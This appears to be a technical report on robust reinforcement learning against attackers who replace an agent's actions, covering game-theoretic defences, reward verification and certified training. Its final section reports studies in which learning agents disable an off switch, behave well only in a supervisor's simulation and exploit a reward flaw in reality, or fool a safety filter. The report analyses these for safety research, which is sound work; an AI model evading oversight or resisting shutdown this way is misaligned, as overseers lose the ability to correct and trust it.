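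Liang and colleagues ran stronger tests than those of 2019. They trained new adversaries from scratch against every defended agent. Some adversaries linked their shifts over time and others did not. Liang and colleagues trained each type of agent ten times and reported the run with the median score under attack. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, GRAD did 17% better than the other defences, which included both 2019 methods, against unlinked shifts and 40% better against linked ones.

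Every attack allowed when the shifts are linked is also allowed when they are not, so a perfect attacker would never do more damage with the link. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked the observations of an agent trained with an earlier defence, WocaR-PPO, a tight link made the attack more effective. They suggest that having fewer options makes a good attack easier to find. If so, the unrestricted attacker had failed to find the worst attack available to it, even though it had trained against that agent.

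A better attack could also lower any score in the table above, because each score shows only what the agent earned against the attacks that the researchers tried. None of these methods guarantees a minimum performance under every attack the threat model allows, as ARRLC's certificate does.

More recent papers also test agents against attackers trained to exploit them. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three such attacks, although they falsify the agent's observations rather than change its actions. It reports results for the agent that did best under attack, which is more flattering than reporting the median. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) presents RACER, which also trains an agent alongside an adversary. After training, the researchers freeze the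 agent and train a new adversary against it. They report better robustness than earlier methods on four MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs each. They give no score under attack for SAC, the ordinary algorithm in the comparison, because it has no adversary of its own. Training an adversary against a frozen SAC agent would have shown how much the adversarial training improved robustness.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) takes controllers trained on recorded data and fine-tunes them while perturbing their actions. Each perturbation multiplies the action by factors that stay the same for the whole episode, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the requested torque. The method does not cover delayed actions, motors that reach their maximum force, or attackers who change the perturbation's direction during an episode.

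## Computing a policy against an attacker who responds to it

If an environment has a manageable number of states and actions, a defender can compute the worst possible attack exactly, and then the policy that does best against it, instead of relying on test attacks like those in the previous section. McMahan and colleagues (AAAI 2024) give methods for both. They do not limit how often the attacker acts, but the defender needs a model of the environment and, for each state s and chosen action a, the list B(s,a) of permitted replacements. The list normally includes a itself, because the attacker can leave the action alone.

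### The attacker's decision process

If the agent has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, and the problem of choosing replacement actions is an ordinary MDP. Each state of this MDP is a pair (s,a) of the environment's state and the action the agent has just chosen. The attacker picks an action a′ from B(s,a), and the environment gives the reward for a′ and moves to a new state. The agent's policy then chooses an action in that state, and the two form the attacker's next pair.

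The attacker's reward depends on its goal. A saboteur, who only wants to do damage, gets −r whenever the agent gets r. Another attacker might get 1 each time the agent takes a target action. In both cases, any standard planning method finds the best attack. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 state-action pairs to consider, or only 100 if the agent's policy doesn't randomise. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm while intercepting actions. McMahan and colleagues show that the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

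Defenders can use the same calculation on their own policies. It gives the lowest expected reward that any attack on the list could cause.

### Committing first

McMahan and colleagues argue against preparing for one particular attack method, because attackers will invent new ones and could lie about their method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker. Their paper models the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it.

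The agent commits to a policy, and the attacker then chooses its best response. The defender wants the policy that leaves the agent with the most reward after that response. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes it will choose the one worst for the agent. Against a saboteur, the defender maximises the agent's lowest expected total reward under any possible attack.

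### Backward induction

If the agent sees the true state and episodes last H steps, the defender can solve the game against a saboteur by starting at the last step and working backwards:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ min over a′ in B(s,a) of Q_h(s,a′) ]

where Q_h is computed from V_{h+1} as before, and V_{H+1} = 0. For each candidate action, the algorithm finds the attacker's most harmful replacement, and then it picks the action with the best result. The robust Bellman equation for random replacement instead averages the best and worst actions with fixed weights.

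In a variant of the earlier two-route problem, a robot chooses a route and then acts once more. At the end of route 1, the robot can go fast (command 01, reward 10), go slowly (command 11, reward 6) or reverse (command 00, reward −20). The attacker can flip one bit of the command, so it can turn "fast" into "slow" or "reverse", but it cannot turn "slow" into "reverse". At the end of route 2, the robot can go left (reward 8) or right (reward 7), and the attacker can swap the two. At the start, the attacker can divert the robot from route 1 to route 2 but not from route 2 to route 1, because a gate on route 1 checks the original command.

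| State | Chosen action | What the attacker can execute | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of route 1 | Fast | Fast (10), slow (6), reverse (−20) | −20 |
| End of route 1 | Slow | Slow (6), fast (10) | 6 |
| End of route 1 | Reverse | Reverse (−20), fast (10) | −20 |
| End of route 2 | Left | Left (8), right (7) | 7 |
| End of route 2 | Right | Right (7), left (8) | 7 |
| Start | Route 1 | Route 1 (6), route 2 (7) | 6 |
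| Start | Route 2 | Route 2 (7) | 7 |

The algorithm solves the first step using the values at the ends of the two routes, 6 for route 1 and 7 for route 2. The robust policy therefore takes route 2 and guarantees 7. The ordinary optimal policy takes route 1 and goes fast, which gives 10 without an attack and −20 with one.

Left and right guarantee the same reward, so the algorithm could choose either. The defender should break such ties in favour of the action that earns more without an attack, here left, because this does not reduce the worst-case reward.

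The calculation is fast because the algorithm solves each state and step separately. With 100 states, five actions and 20 steps, it computes 10,000 Q-values and makes at most 50,000 comparisons. An exhaustive search would have to check about 10^1398 deterministic policies.

As with the bounded shifts of the previous section, randomising doesn't help against an attacker who sees which action the agent has drawn. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between route 1, which gets 6, and route 2, which gets 7, it averages 6.5, which is less than it gets by always taking route 2. No mixture can guarantee more than its best member. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves more generally that, for discounted rewards, some deterministic policy is optimal if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This result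 also applies when the adversary's options are a finite set, such as a list of replacements.

Grand-Clément also shows that it makes no difference in this setting whether the agent or the attacker commits first. In the example, even if the attacker announced in advance that it would turn "fast" into "reverse" and "left" into "right" and leave everything else alone, the robot still could not get more than 7. An attacker that has already worked out the best replacement for every state and action therefore gains nothing from learning the agent's policy first.

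For discounted rewards without a fixed horizon, McMahan and colleagues show that the best policy against an attacker doesn't need to change over time and that computing it also takes polynomial time. An agent can also learn this policy by training against an attacker that learns at the same time. Each side must use a method that doesn't require seeing the other's moves, because the agent sees only the effects of the attacker's replacements.

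### Attackers with aims of their own

For an attacker who is not a saboteur, the algorithm keeps a second set of values for the attacker's rewards. For each candidate action, it finds the replacement the attacker would prefer, then picks the candidate whose replacement leaves the agent best off. (The formula in the main text uses the reward of the chosen action, but the appendix correctly uses that of the executed action.) McMahan and colleagues state that this gives the best policy to commit to, and that randomising doesn't help here either.

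Both claims are false in general. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) gives a small game that one can rewrite as an attack on actions. A robot sets off, and the attacker can let it go or send it to a depot. At the depot, the robot gets 0 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker lets it go, the robot then chooses between two actions, and the attacker cannot interfere with that choice. Action X gives the robot 2 and the attacker 0, and action Y gives the robot 0 and the attacker 2.

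Backward induction picks X at the second step. The attacker then expects 0 from letting the robot go, so it sends the robot to the depot, and the robot gets 0. If the robot instead commits to choosing Y with probability 51%, the attacker expects 1.02 from letting it go, which is more than the 1 it gets from the depot, and the robot gets 0.98 on average. At exactly 50%, the attacker is indifferent, and a cautious defender has to assume that it would choose the depot. The robot's average payoff can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 but not reach it, so no policy is optimal.

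The proof fails because it lets the agent choose the best action anew at each step, while a commitment can require the agent to take a later action it would rather avoid. The proof does hold against a saboteur. Any outcome the saboteur would welcome is bad for the agent, so the agent gains nothing from such a commitment.

Finding the best commitment can also be much harder. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) report in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that the problem is NP-hard when the players take turns, chance affects the outcome and the responding player has its own payoffs. (No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.) Such games can be rewritten as attacks on actions by letting the attacker substitute any action in some states and none in the others, so the problem should be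 NP-hard here too. For games without chance, Aradhye and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for agents that can remember earlier moves. If the attacker departs from the planned course, the agent punishes it for the rest of the game.

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can still plan for a saboteur, who tries to do as much harm as possible. The resulting guarantee holds for every attacker with the same list of replacements, because none of them can do more harm than the saboteur. But the policy may be too cautious. In the depot example, planning for a saboteur guarantees only 0.

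### Falsified observations

Backward induction no longer works if the attacker can also falsify what the agent observes. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is then NP-hard, including when the agent and the attacker can use only memoryless policies.

In the proof, the attacker can show only one false observation in each state, so it has no choice to make. Several states may share the same false observation. Suppose two rooms look identical to a robot, and the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot without memory must use the same rule in both rooms. The best rule depends on how likely the robot is to be in each room, which depends on its earlier choices. The defender therefore can't solve the states separately. This is a partially observable decision problem, and researchers already knew that finding the best policy without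 memory for such problems is NP-hard.

Even the goal is harder to define when the attacker responds to the policy. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which deals with attacks on observations, notes that an optimal policy exists for a known starting state, but that different starting states may require different policies. It proposes looking for one policy that is nearly optimal from every starting state, and leaves finding such a policy as an open problem.

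### The grid experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested their methods on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one, and can move in four directions or stay in place. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 for entering a lava cell. The attacker can interfere only in two regions, one towards the top right and one towards the bottom left, but can execute any action there.

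The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the agent can collect a total reward of at most 3, on steps 18, 19 and 20. The ordinary optimal policy earns this total when there is no attack, but its route passes through the top-right region. The best attack on the agent's actions reduces the total to −160, the equivalent of eight lava penalties. The best attack on its observations reduces the total to −100, and the best attack on the environment's state reduces it to 0.

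The robust policy takes a route between the two regions and again gets 3, even under the strongest attack.

This result depends heavily on the layout. The gap between the regions contains a route of 18 moves, so the agent loses no reward by staying safe. A detour of two moves would have reduced the total to 1. If every route to the goal had passed a cell where the attacker could push the agent into lava, the best policy would have been to stay at the start and collect 0. The defender also knew where attacks were possible. The algorithm treats all other cells as safe, so the guarantee does not cover attacks in them.

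The experiment also tests only one of the two ways the method can protect an agent. The agent avoids states where the attacker can interfere, but it never has to choose an action because the attacker's possible replacements for it are less harmful, as the robot does when it goes slowly at the end of route 1.

### When every action can be replaced everywhere

If the attacker can execute any action in any state, all the lists are the same, and the inner minimum is equal for every choice. The equation becomes

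V_h(s) = min over a′ of Q_h(s,a′)

so the agent has no influence on what happens, as when the replacement probability is 1. On the grid, the attacker would walk the agent to the nearest lava and keep it there. If that lava is six moves from the start and every step in lava costs 20, the agent loses 300 whatever its policy.

Slightly restricting the attacker can greatly increase the robust policy's reward. If the attacker can change every move into any other action but cannot make a stationary robot move, perhaps because the robot has a mechanical brake, the robust policy stays at the start and gets 0 instead of −300. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may be useless against an attacker who is too powerful, and recommend better detection to reduce what the attacker can do without being caught.

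A cap on the number of changes is another such restriction. The algorithm can handle it if the state also records k, the number of changes the attacker has left. In the original two-route problem, route 1 ends with rewards of 10 or −20 and route 2 with 8 or 7, and the attacker can replace any action. The results are:

- With no changes, the agent takes route 1 and gets 10.
- With one change, route 1 guarantees only −20. Route 2 guarantees 7, because an attacker who diverts the agent to route 1 has no change left to use there.
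- With two changes, the attacker can divert the agent to route 1 and then execute the worst action, so both choices lead to −20.

With one change per episode, backward induction with a count therefore avoids the mistake that planning for random replacement made earlier.

However, the agent has to know k. A robot that chose route 2 and finds itself on route 1 can tell that the attacker has used a change. If two actions can lead to the same state, the agent may not notice the change, and k becomes a hidden part of the state. The problem is then partially observable again, unless the agent can find out which action the environment executed.

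## Learning when the executed action can be seen or checked

An agent that finds out which action the environment executed can credit each reward to the action that produced it, as Liu and Lai's attacker does. This removes most of the damage in a bandit, and the agent doesn't need to know or guess a limit on the number of changed actions.

### UCB with executed counts

Suppose the agent can check a website's display log after every round to see which ad ran. The agent uses the UCB1 rule as before, except that the average and the count n(a) now cover the rounds in which the environment executed arm a. The standard analysis of UCB1 then gives a regret bound with little extra work. The derivation is this report's own, not taken from the papers on action attacks.

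1. Every reward recorded for arm a is a fresh draw from arm a's distribution, whether the agent or the attacker picked the arm. The true mean therefore lies within the confidence radius with high probability, whatever the attacker does.
2. The agent chooses a worse arm a only if its index is at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least μ*. The index of arm a is at most μ(a) + 2√(2 ln T / n(a)), so the agent stops choosing it once n(a) exceeds 8 ln T / Δ(a)².
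3. Whenever the agent chooses arm a and the attacker does not interfere, n(a) rises by one. This happens at most 8 ln T / Δ(a)² times on average, plus a constant smaller than 5.
4. In the remaining rounds the attacker changed the action. There are at most A of these, and each costs at most D, the largest gap.

The expected regret is therefore at most

(sum of 8 ln T / Δ(a) + 5Δ(a) over the worse arms) + A·D

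whether we count chosen or executed arms. The agent cannot avoid the last term if we count executed arms, because the attacker can execute the worst arm in A of the rounds in which the agent chooses the best one.

In Liu and Lai's ten-arm simulation, the attacker could change 2,000 actions. A version of UCB that counts the executed arms would lose about 40 through exploration and at most 1,800 through the changes. MOUCB, which does not see the executed arms and assumed a limit of 3,000 changes, loses about 48,600.

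The difference is larger when the agent doesn't know a limit on the number of changed actions. For ten arms and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for an agent that sees the executed arms is about 3,200 + A. With 2,000 changed actions, this is 5,200, while a correct fixed guess of 2,000 gives 23,200 and PE-WR's bound is already vacuous because of its KC² term. With 100,000 changed actions, all the earlier bounds are vacuous, but the bound for the agent that sees the executed arms is still about 10% of the largest possible reward.

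The factor K disappears because the attacker can no longer save its changes while the agent tries other arms. If the attacker replaces the good arm, an agent that sees the executed arm knows it has not tested the good arm yet and chooses it again. The attacker then has to use a change in every round, and has none left after A rounds.

The same argument applies to environments with states. An optimistic learner such as UCBVI that records the executed action at every step has accurate data on rewards and transitions. Attacks then reduce its reward by at most H per attacked episode, so A changes add at most A·H to its usual regret. Without this information, the added regret can be of order SNH·A. With ten states (S), five actions (N) and ten steps per episode (H), that is 500 per changed action instead of 10, ignoring constants.

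### When the replacement depends on the outcome

The first step of the derivation assumes that the attacker picks the replacement without knowing how that round will turn out. This assumption can fail in clinical trials, where patients do not always take the treatment an algorithm recommends, for reasons that may be related to their health.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) compares three ways of recording such results: under the recommended treatment, under the treatment the patient took, or only when the two match. Recording the treatment taken can speed up learning, for example when each treatment works equally well for everyone and no patient deliberately does the opposite of the recommendation. But it can also cause linear regret.

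In one of their examples, rich and healthy patients always take a treatment, while poorer, less healthy patients take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's well-being by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor. If the two groups are equally large and the algorithm recommends the treatment half of the time, patients who took it average about 0.42 and patients who did not average 0, so the algorithm wrongly estimates that the treatment helps. Keeping only the rounds where the recommendation and the treatment match does not solve the problem either.

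An attacker could do the same on a website by recognising visitors who click on almost anything and showing them a poor ad. The agent's records would be correct, but the poor ad would look good. The agent can still use the log to count the changes. If it keeps only matching rounds, and the attacker has replaced m of its n + m choices of an arm, the missing rewards can shift that arm's average by at most m/(n + m) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can add this amount to the confidence radius, so it still needs no guess at A. (This rule is also a suggestion made here, and nobody appears to have tested it.)

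Della Penna and colleagues run three bandit algorithms, one for each way of recording results, and a fourth that learns which of the three to follow. One of the three ignores the treatment taken and keeps its usual guarantee of sublinear regret, so the combination has sublinear regret too. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the combination saved 9.2 more patients than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored what patients took. The guarantee assumes that patients' behaviour follows a fixed distribution, but an attacker's behaviour may not.

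### Learning the pattern of replacements

If the replacements follow a fixed pattern, the agent can learn the pattern as well. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) uses the executed actions to estimate both the mean of each arm and the probability that choosing one arm leads to another. The agent then chooses whichever arm leads to the best result on average. For example, if the environment always swaps two arms, the agent learns to choose the worse one.

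The experiment used a two-armed bandit with two contexts and measured regret against the best choice available under the interference. When 60% to 70% of the actions were swapped, the paper's method had an average regret of 5.7. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which credits the reward to the chosen arm, had 19.5. A version that kept only the rounds where the chosen and executed arms matched had 233.6, because it learned which arm was better but not that choosing that arm usually led to the other one being played.

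When the executed actions are hidden, several explanations can fit the same data. For example, two arms with mean rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 and a 30% chance of a swap produce average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, as do two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.4 and no interference. Stirn and Jebara's method for this case therefore has no guarantee of finding the true values. With an initial period of random exploration, it averaged 18.9 in the same test, hardly better than ordinary Thompson sampling.

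Even an agent that sees the executed action has incomplete information about the interference. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) points out that the experimenter learns what a patient did when assigned one treatment, but not what the same patient would have done if assigned another.

### Commands that get lost

Seeing the executed arm helps much less when commands are lost at random. Karakas, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?*, consider a learner that sends its choices to a remote device over an unreliable link. The link loses each message with a fixed probability p, and the device then repeats the last arm it received. They prove that when p is at least 0.5, every algorithm has regret of at least order

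√(KT) + K/(1 − p)

on some bandit, even if the device confirms every message that arrives. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (2024) studies the same problem without confirmations, and its regret is already of this order up to logarithmic factors.

The second term is roughly the time it takes for K messages to arrive, and confirmations do not make them arrive sooner. Without confirmations, the learner can repeat each message until it has almost certainly arrived. If p is 0.9, about 131 repetitions reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. A learner that receives confirmations can stop at the first success, after ten messages on average, and does not need to know p. Karakas and colleagues combine this with successive elimination, which plays each arm many times in a row. Once the first message for an arm has arrived, later losses do no harm because the device keeps playing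 that arm.

Blind repetition works only because messages are lost at random. An attacker who sees the messages could block all 131, and without confirmations the learner would not notice.

### Paying for verified rewards

When constant monitoring takes too many resources, the agent may still be able to check some rounds. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies limited checking for attacks on rewards. The attacker can falsify every reward the agent doesn't check, but a checked reward is the true reward of the chosen arm.

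Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC (for explore-then-commit), tries the arms until it can identify the best one with an error probability of at most 1/T, and verifies every reward in this phase. It then plays only that arm and ignores all further rewards, so changing them has no effect. The expected regret is of order log T / Δ(a), summed over the worse arms, and the expected number of checks is of order log T / Δ(a)². Both bounds hold no matter how many rewards the attacker changes.

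In the earlier three-arm example (means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, a million rounds), this comes to about 115 checks, ignoring constants. Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of checks must grow at least about as fast as log T to keep regret logarithmic. If the attacker reports 0 for every unchecked reward, only the checks give any information about the arms.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end of the run. Secure-UCB is meant to avoid this by mixing exploration with exploitation. Its index uses the margin √(400 ln T / n(a)), where n(a) counts only the verified rewards from arm a. It verifies the chosen arm's reward while n(a) is at most 1,200 ln T divided by the square of a cautious estimate of the smallest gap.

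In the published pseudo-code, an unchecked reward changes neither the averages nor the counts, so after the first unchecked round every index stays the same and the agent plays the same arm until the end. Secure-UCB is therefore another explore-then-commit algorithm, with much larger constants. Ignoring noise, it checks about the first 173,000 rounds in the three-arm example, or 17% of the run.

With a fixed budget of B checks and an attacker without limits, every algorithm has regret of at least order

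T·√(K/B)

on some bandit. For ten arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this is about 32,000, leaving out the constant. The result is compatible with the logarithmic number of checks above, which assumes fixed gaps. B checks spread over K arms cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than √(K/B), and the agent may lose this much in every round. If each check costs as much as one unit of reward, the best compromise between checks and regret still costs on the order of T^(2/3) in total.

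Secure-BARBAR defends against an attacker who acts before the agent chooses and whose changes to the rewards total C. It has a limited verification budget B, which it uses to verify the first B/K rewards of each of the K arms. It then keeps later estimates for each arm within a certain distance of that arm's verified average. For example, if the verified average is 0.9 and the permitted distance is 0.05, an attacker who makes later rewards average 0.2 can lower the estimate only to 0.85.

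Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret has a term of K times the smaller of C and T·√(K/B), so this term stops growing with C once C is large. But the constants in the proof are so large that, with ten arms and error probabilities of 5%, the second quantity falls below T only if the agent can make more than 10¹⁷ checks. Rangi and colleagues also sketch a version for attackers who see the agent's choice first, but it requires knowing C, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

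### Whether verified rewards stop changed actions

Verifying the reward protects against changed actions only if the check also covers the agent's command. Suppose a digital signature proves that nobody altered the reward. If the attacker executes arm 3 when the agent chooses arm 1, the reward still passes the check, but it came from the wrong arm.

This would defeat Secure-ETC. In the three-arm example, the attacker executes arm 3 each time the agent tries arm 1 during exploration. The agent then commits to arm 2 and loses 0.4 in every later round, even if the attacker stops. The attacker needs at most one change for each time the agent tries arm 1.

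Checking rewards would not be enough against the combined attack on actions and rewards in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* either. It would remove the false zeros, but every action would seem to give the same results as the target action. The agent would have no reason to prefer the target policy, but it couldn't discover a better one.

Rangi and colleagues suggest a secure channel or an audit as ways to verify rewards. Either could be extended to actions:

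- A channel that protects the command as well as the reward makes a verified reward what their proofs assume, the true reward of the chosen arm. The agent then finds the best arm with a logarithmic number of checks. The attacker can still change unchecked actions afterwards, and each change costs up to D.
- An audit that reveals the executed arm also gives the agent accurate data, as long as nobody changes the rewards. But the attacker can replace the arms that the agent wants to test, so the agent may need up to A additional checks.

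### Inferring the executed action from its effects

A robot may be able to work out what its motors did without a log, like the delivery robot that ended up in the dead end. If it knows its surroundings and no two actions can lead to the same place, one observation is enough to identify the executed action. A bandit agent observes only the reward, and one reward is usually weak evidence of which action was executed.

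Small shifts in continuous actions are harder to detect. Suppose the controller predicts how the robot will respond to each command, and noise causes prediction errors with a standard deviation equivalent to 0.2 units of torque. If an attacker adds 0.2 in the same direction at every step, the average error over 25 steps is five standard deviations from zero. If the attacker keeps changing direction, the average error stays near zero but the variance doubles, and the controller needs about 50 steps to detect this with similar confidence. For shifts of 0.02, the controller needs 2,500 steps if the direction is constant and 500,000 if it keeps changing.

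These are rough calculations for normally distributed noise, not measured detection rates. They assume that the controller has an accurate model of the robot and that the attacker cannot alter the sensor readings. An alarm would not prove an attack, because a heavier load or a worn motor can cause similar errors.

### Certified training on tampered logs

In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn entirely from recorded data. If an attacker changed actions while the data were being collected, the data may contain false records that nobody can check later. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) calculate how much such tampering could change the trained policy.

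MuCD adds random noise to the updates during training to limit the influence of any small part of the data on the result. This is a form of differential privacy, which was originally designed to keep published results from revealing too much about any one person in a dataset. MuCD trains several policies this way and gives two kinds of certificate, each for up to r changes to the data.

The action certificate covers one state at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy trained on the altered data chooses the same action in that state as one trained on the clean data. The certificate does not guarantee that the action is good.

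The policy certificate gives a lower limit on the expected total reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected reward after training on clean data, the expected reward after training on altered data is at least

e^(−κ)·(J − b·δ′)

Here κ and δ′ measure how strongly r changes can influence training, and κ grows with r. (Liu and colleagues call them ε and δ.) If b = 100, J = 80, κ = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.001, the guarantee is about 48. More noise lowers κ for the same r but may also lower J.

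A change can be an altered transition (one record of a state, action, reward and next state) or an altered trajectory (a whole episode). Only altered trajectories fit an attacker who intercepts actions during data collection, because a changed action also affects the rest of the episode. The certificate counts an episode as one change however many of its actions the attacker replaced, so an attacker who replaces one action per episode exceeds the limit with the fewest replacements.

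In experiments, Liu and colleagues' method, MuCD, guaranteed at least half of the clean performance with up to 7% of the training data altered, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method, COPA. MuCD also covers continuous actions and random environments, while COPA works only with discrete actions and deterministic environments, and its reward guarantee applies to individual trajectories. Neither method's guarantee covers an attacker who changes the agent's actions after deployment.

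### Learning rules that ignore changes and rules that avoid them

An agent with accurate records of the executed actions can still fail to guard against future attacks. Suppose an attacker in the original two-route problem replaces 10% of the final actions with the worst one. A Q-learning agent that credits rewards to the executed actions learns every reward correctly, values route 1 at 10 and takes it. It then gets 7 on average, while route 2 would have given 7.9. An agent that credits rewards to the actions it chose learns these averages and takes route 2.

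Langlois and Everitt analyse such cases with the modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary MDP with an additional rule that gives the probability of each executed action, depending on the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule stays the same throughout training, and can represent a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. The agent sees the executed action and updates the value of that action. What it finally learns depends on which next action the update assumes:

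- Q-learning assumes that the agent will execute the best action in the next state. It converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody changed any actions.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, without the change. It converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment executed. It learns to avoid states in which changes reduce its reward, but ignores the possibility that its current action will be changed. In some environments it has no stable solution.
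- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They adapt to the changes in any way that increases reward.

The results for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa hold only if the agent keeps executing every action in every state during training. A supervisor who always blocks an action would prevent this.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives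 −3.

In the second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment often replaces its actions with random ones. The average rewards below follow from the published rewards and the learned policies.

| Learning rule | Behaviour in the first environment | Average reward there | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
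|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, exploits the flaw everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The policies in the first environment were the same in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw when it reached the real task, where an honest agent would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning did worst, and the supervisor caught it every time it reached the real task.

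### When the change is a legitimate intervention

Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable in the first environment, despite their low rewards, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. More generally, a designer may want an agent to learn as if nobody had intervened. For example, if a human takes the wheel during training to keep a self-driving car on the road, the car should not learn to rely on being rescued or to avoid the human. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

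The agent should respond to the whisky in the opposite way, because it should avoid damaging its own ability to act. None of the four rules handled both the whisky and the off switch correctly. Langlois and Everitt solve this by choosing which action the agent records. If Q-learning records the action it chose after drinking, the random movements count as part of the environment, and it learns to avoid the whisky. This is possible only when the change depends on what the agent would do in the current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

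The same reasoning suggests that hiding interventions from a learner is risky. If a Q-learning agent records "move right" when the supervisor has stopped it, the agent learns that moving right fails near the supervisor, which gives it an incentive to disable the off switch. Showing the agent the executed action removes that incentive.

Defences against attackers can have the same side effect. In McMahan and colleagues' grid experiment, the robust policy avoided the two regions where an attacker could interfere. If a human supervisor had been overriding actions in those regions, the same method would have taught the agent to stay where the supervisor could not override it.

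A designer could have the agent record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the chosen action when the change comes from damage or an attack. The system would then need a reliable way to identify what caused each change. An attacker could benefit by passing off its changes as the supervisor's, because the agent would learn to ignore them.
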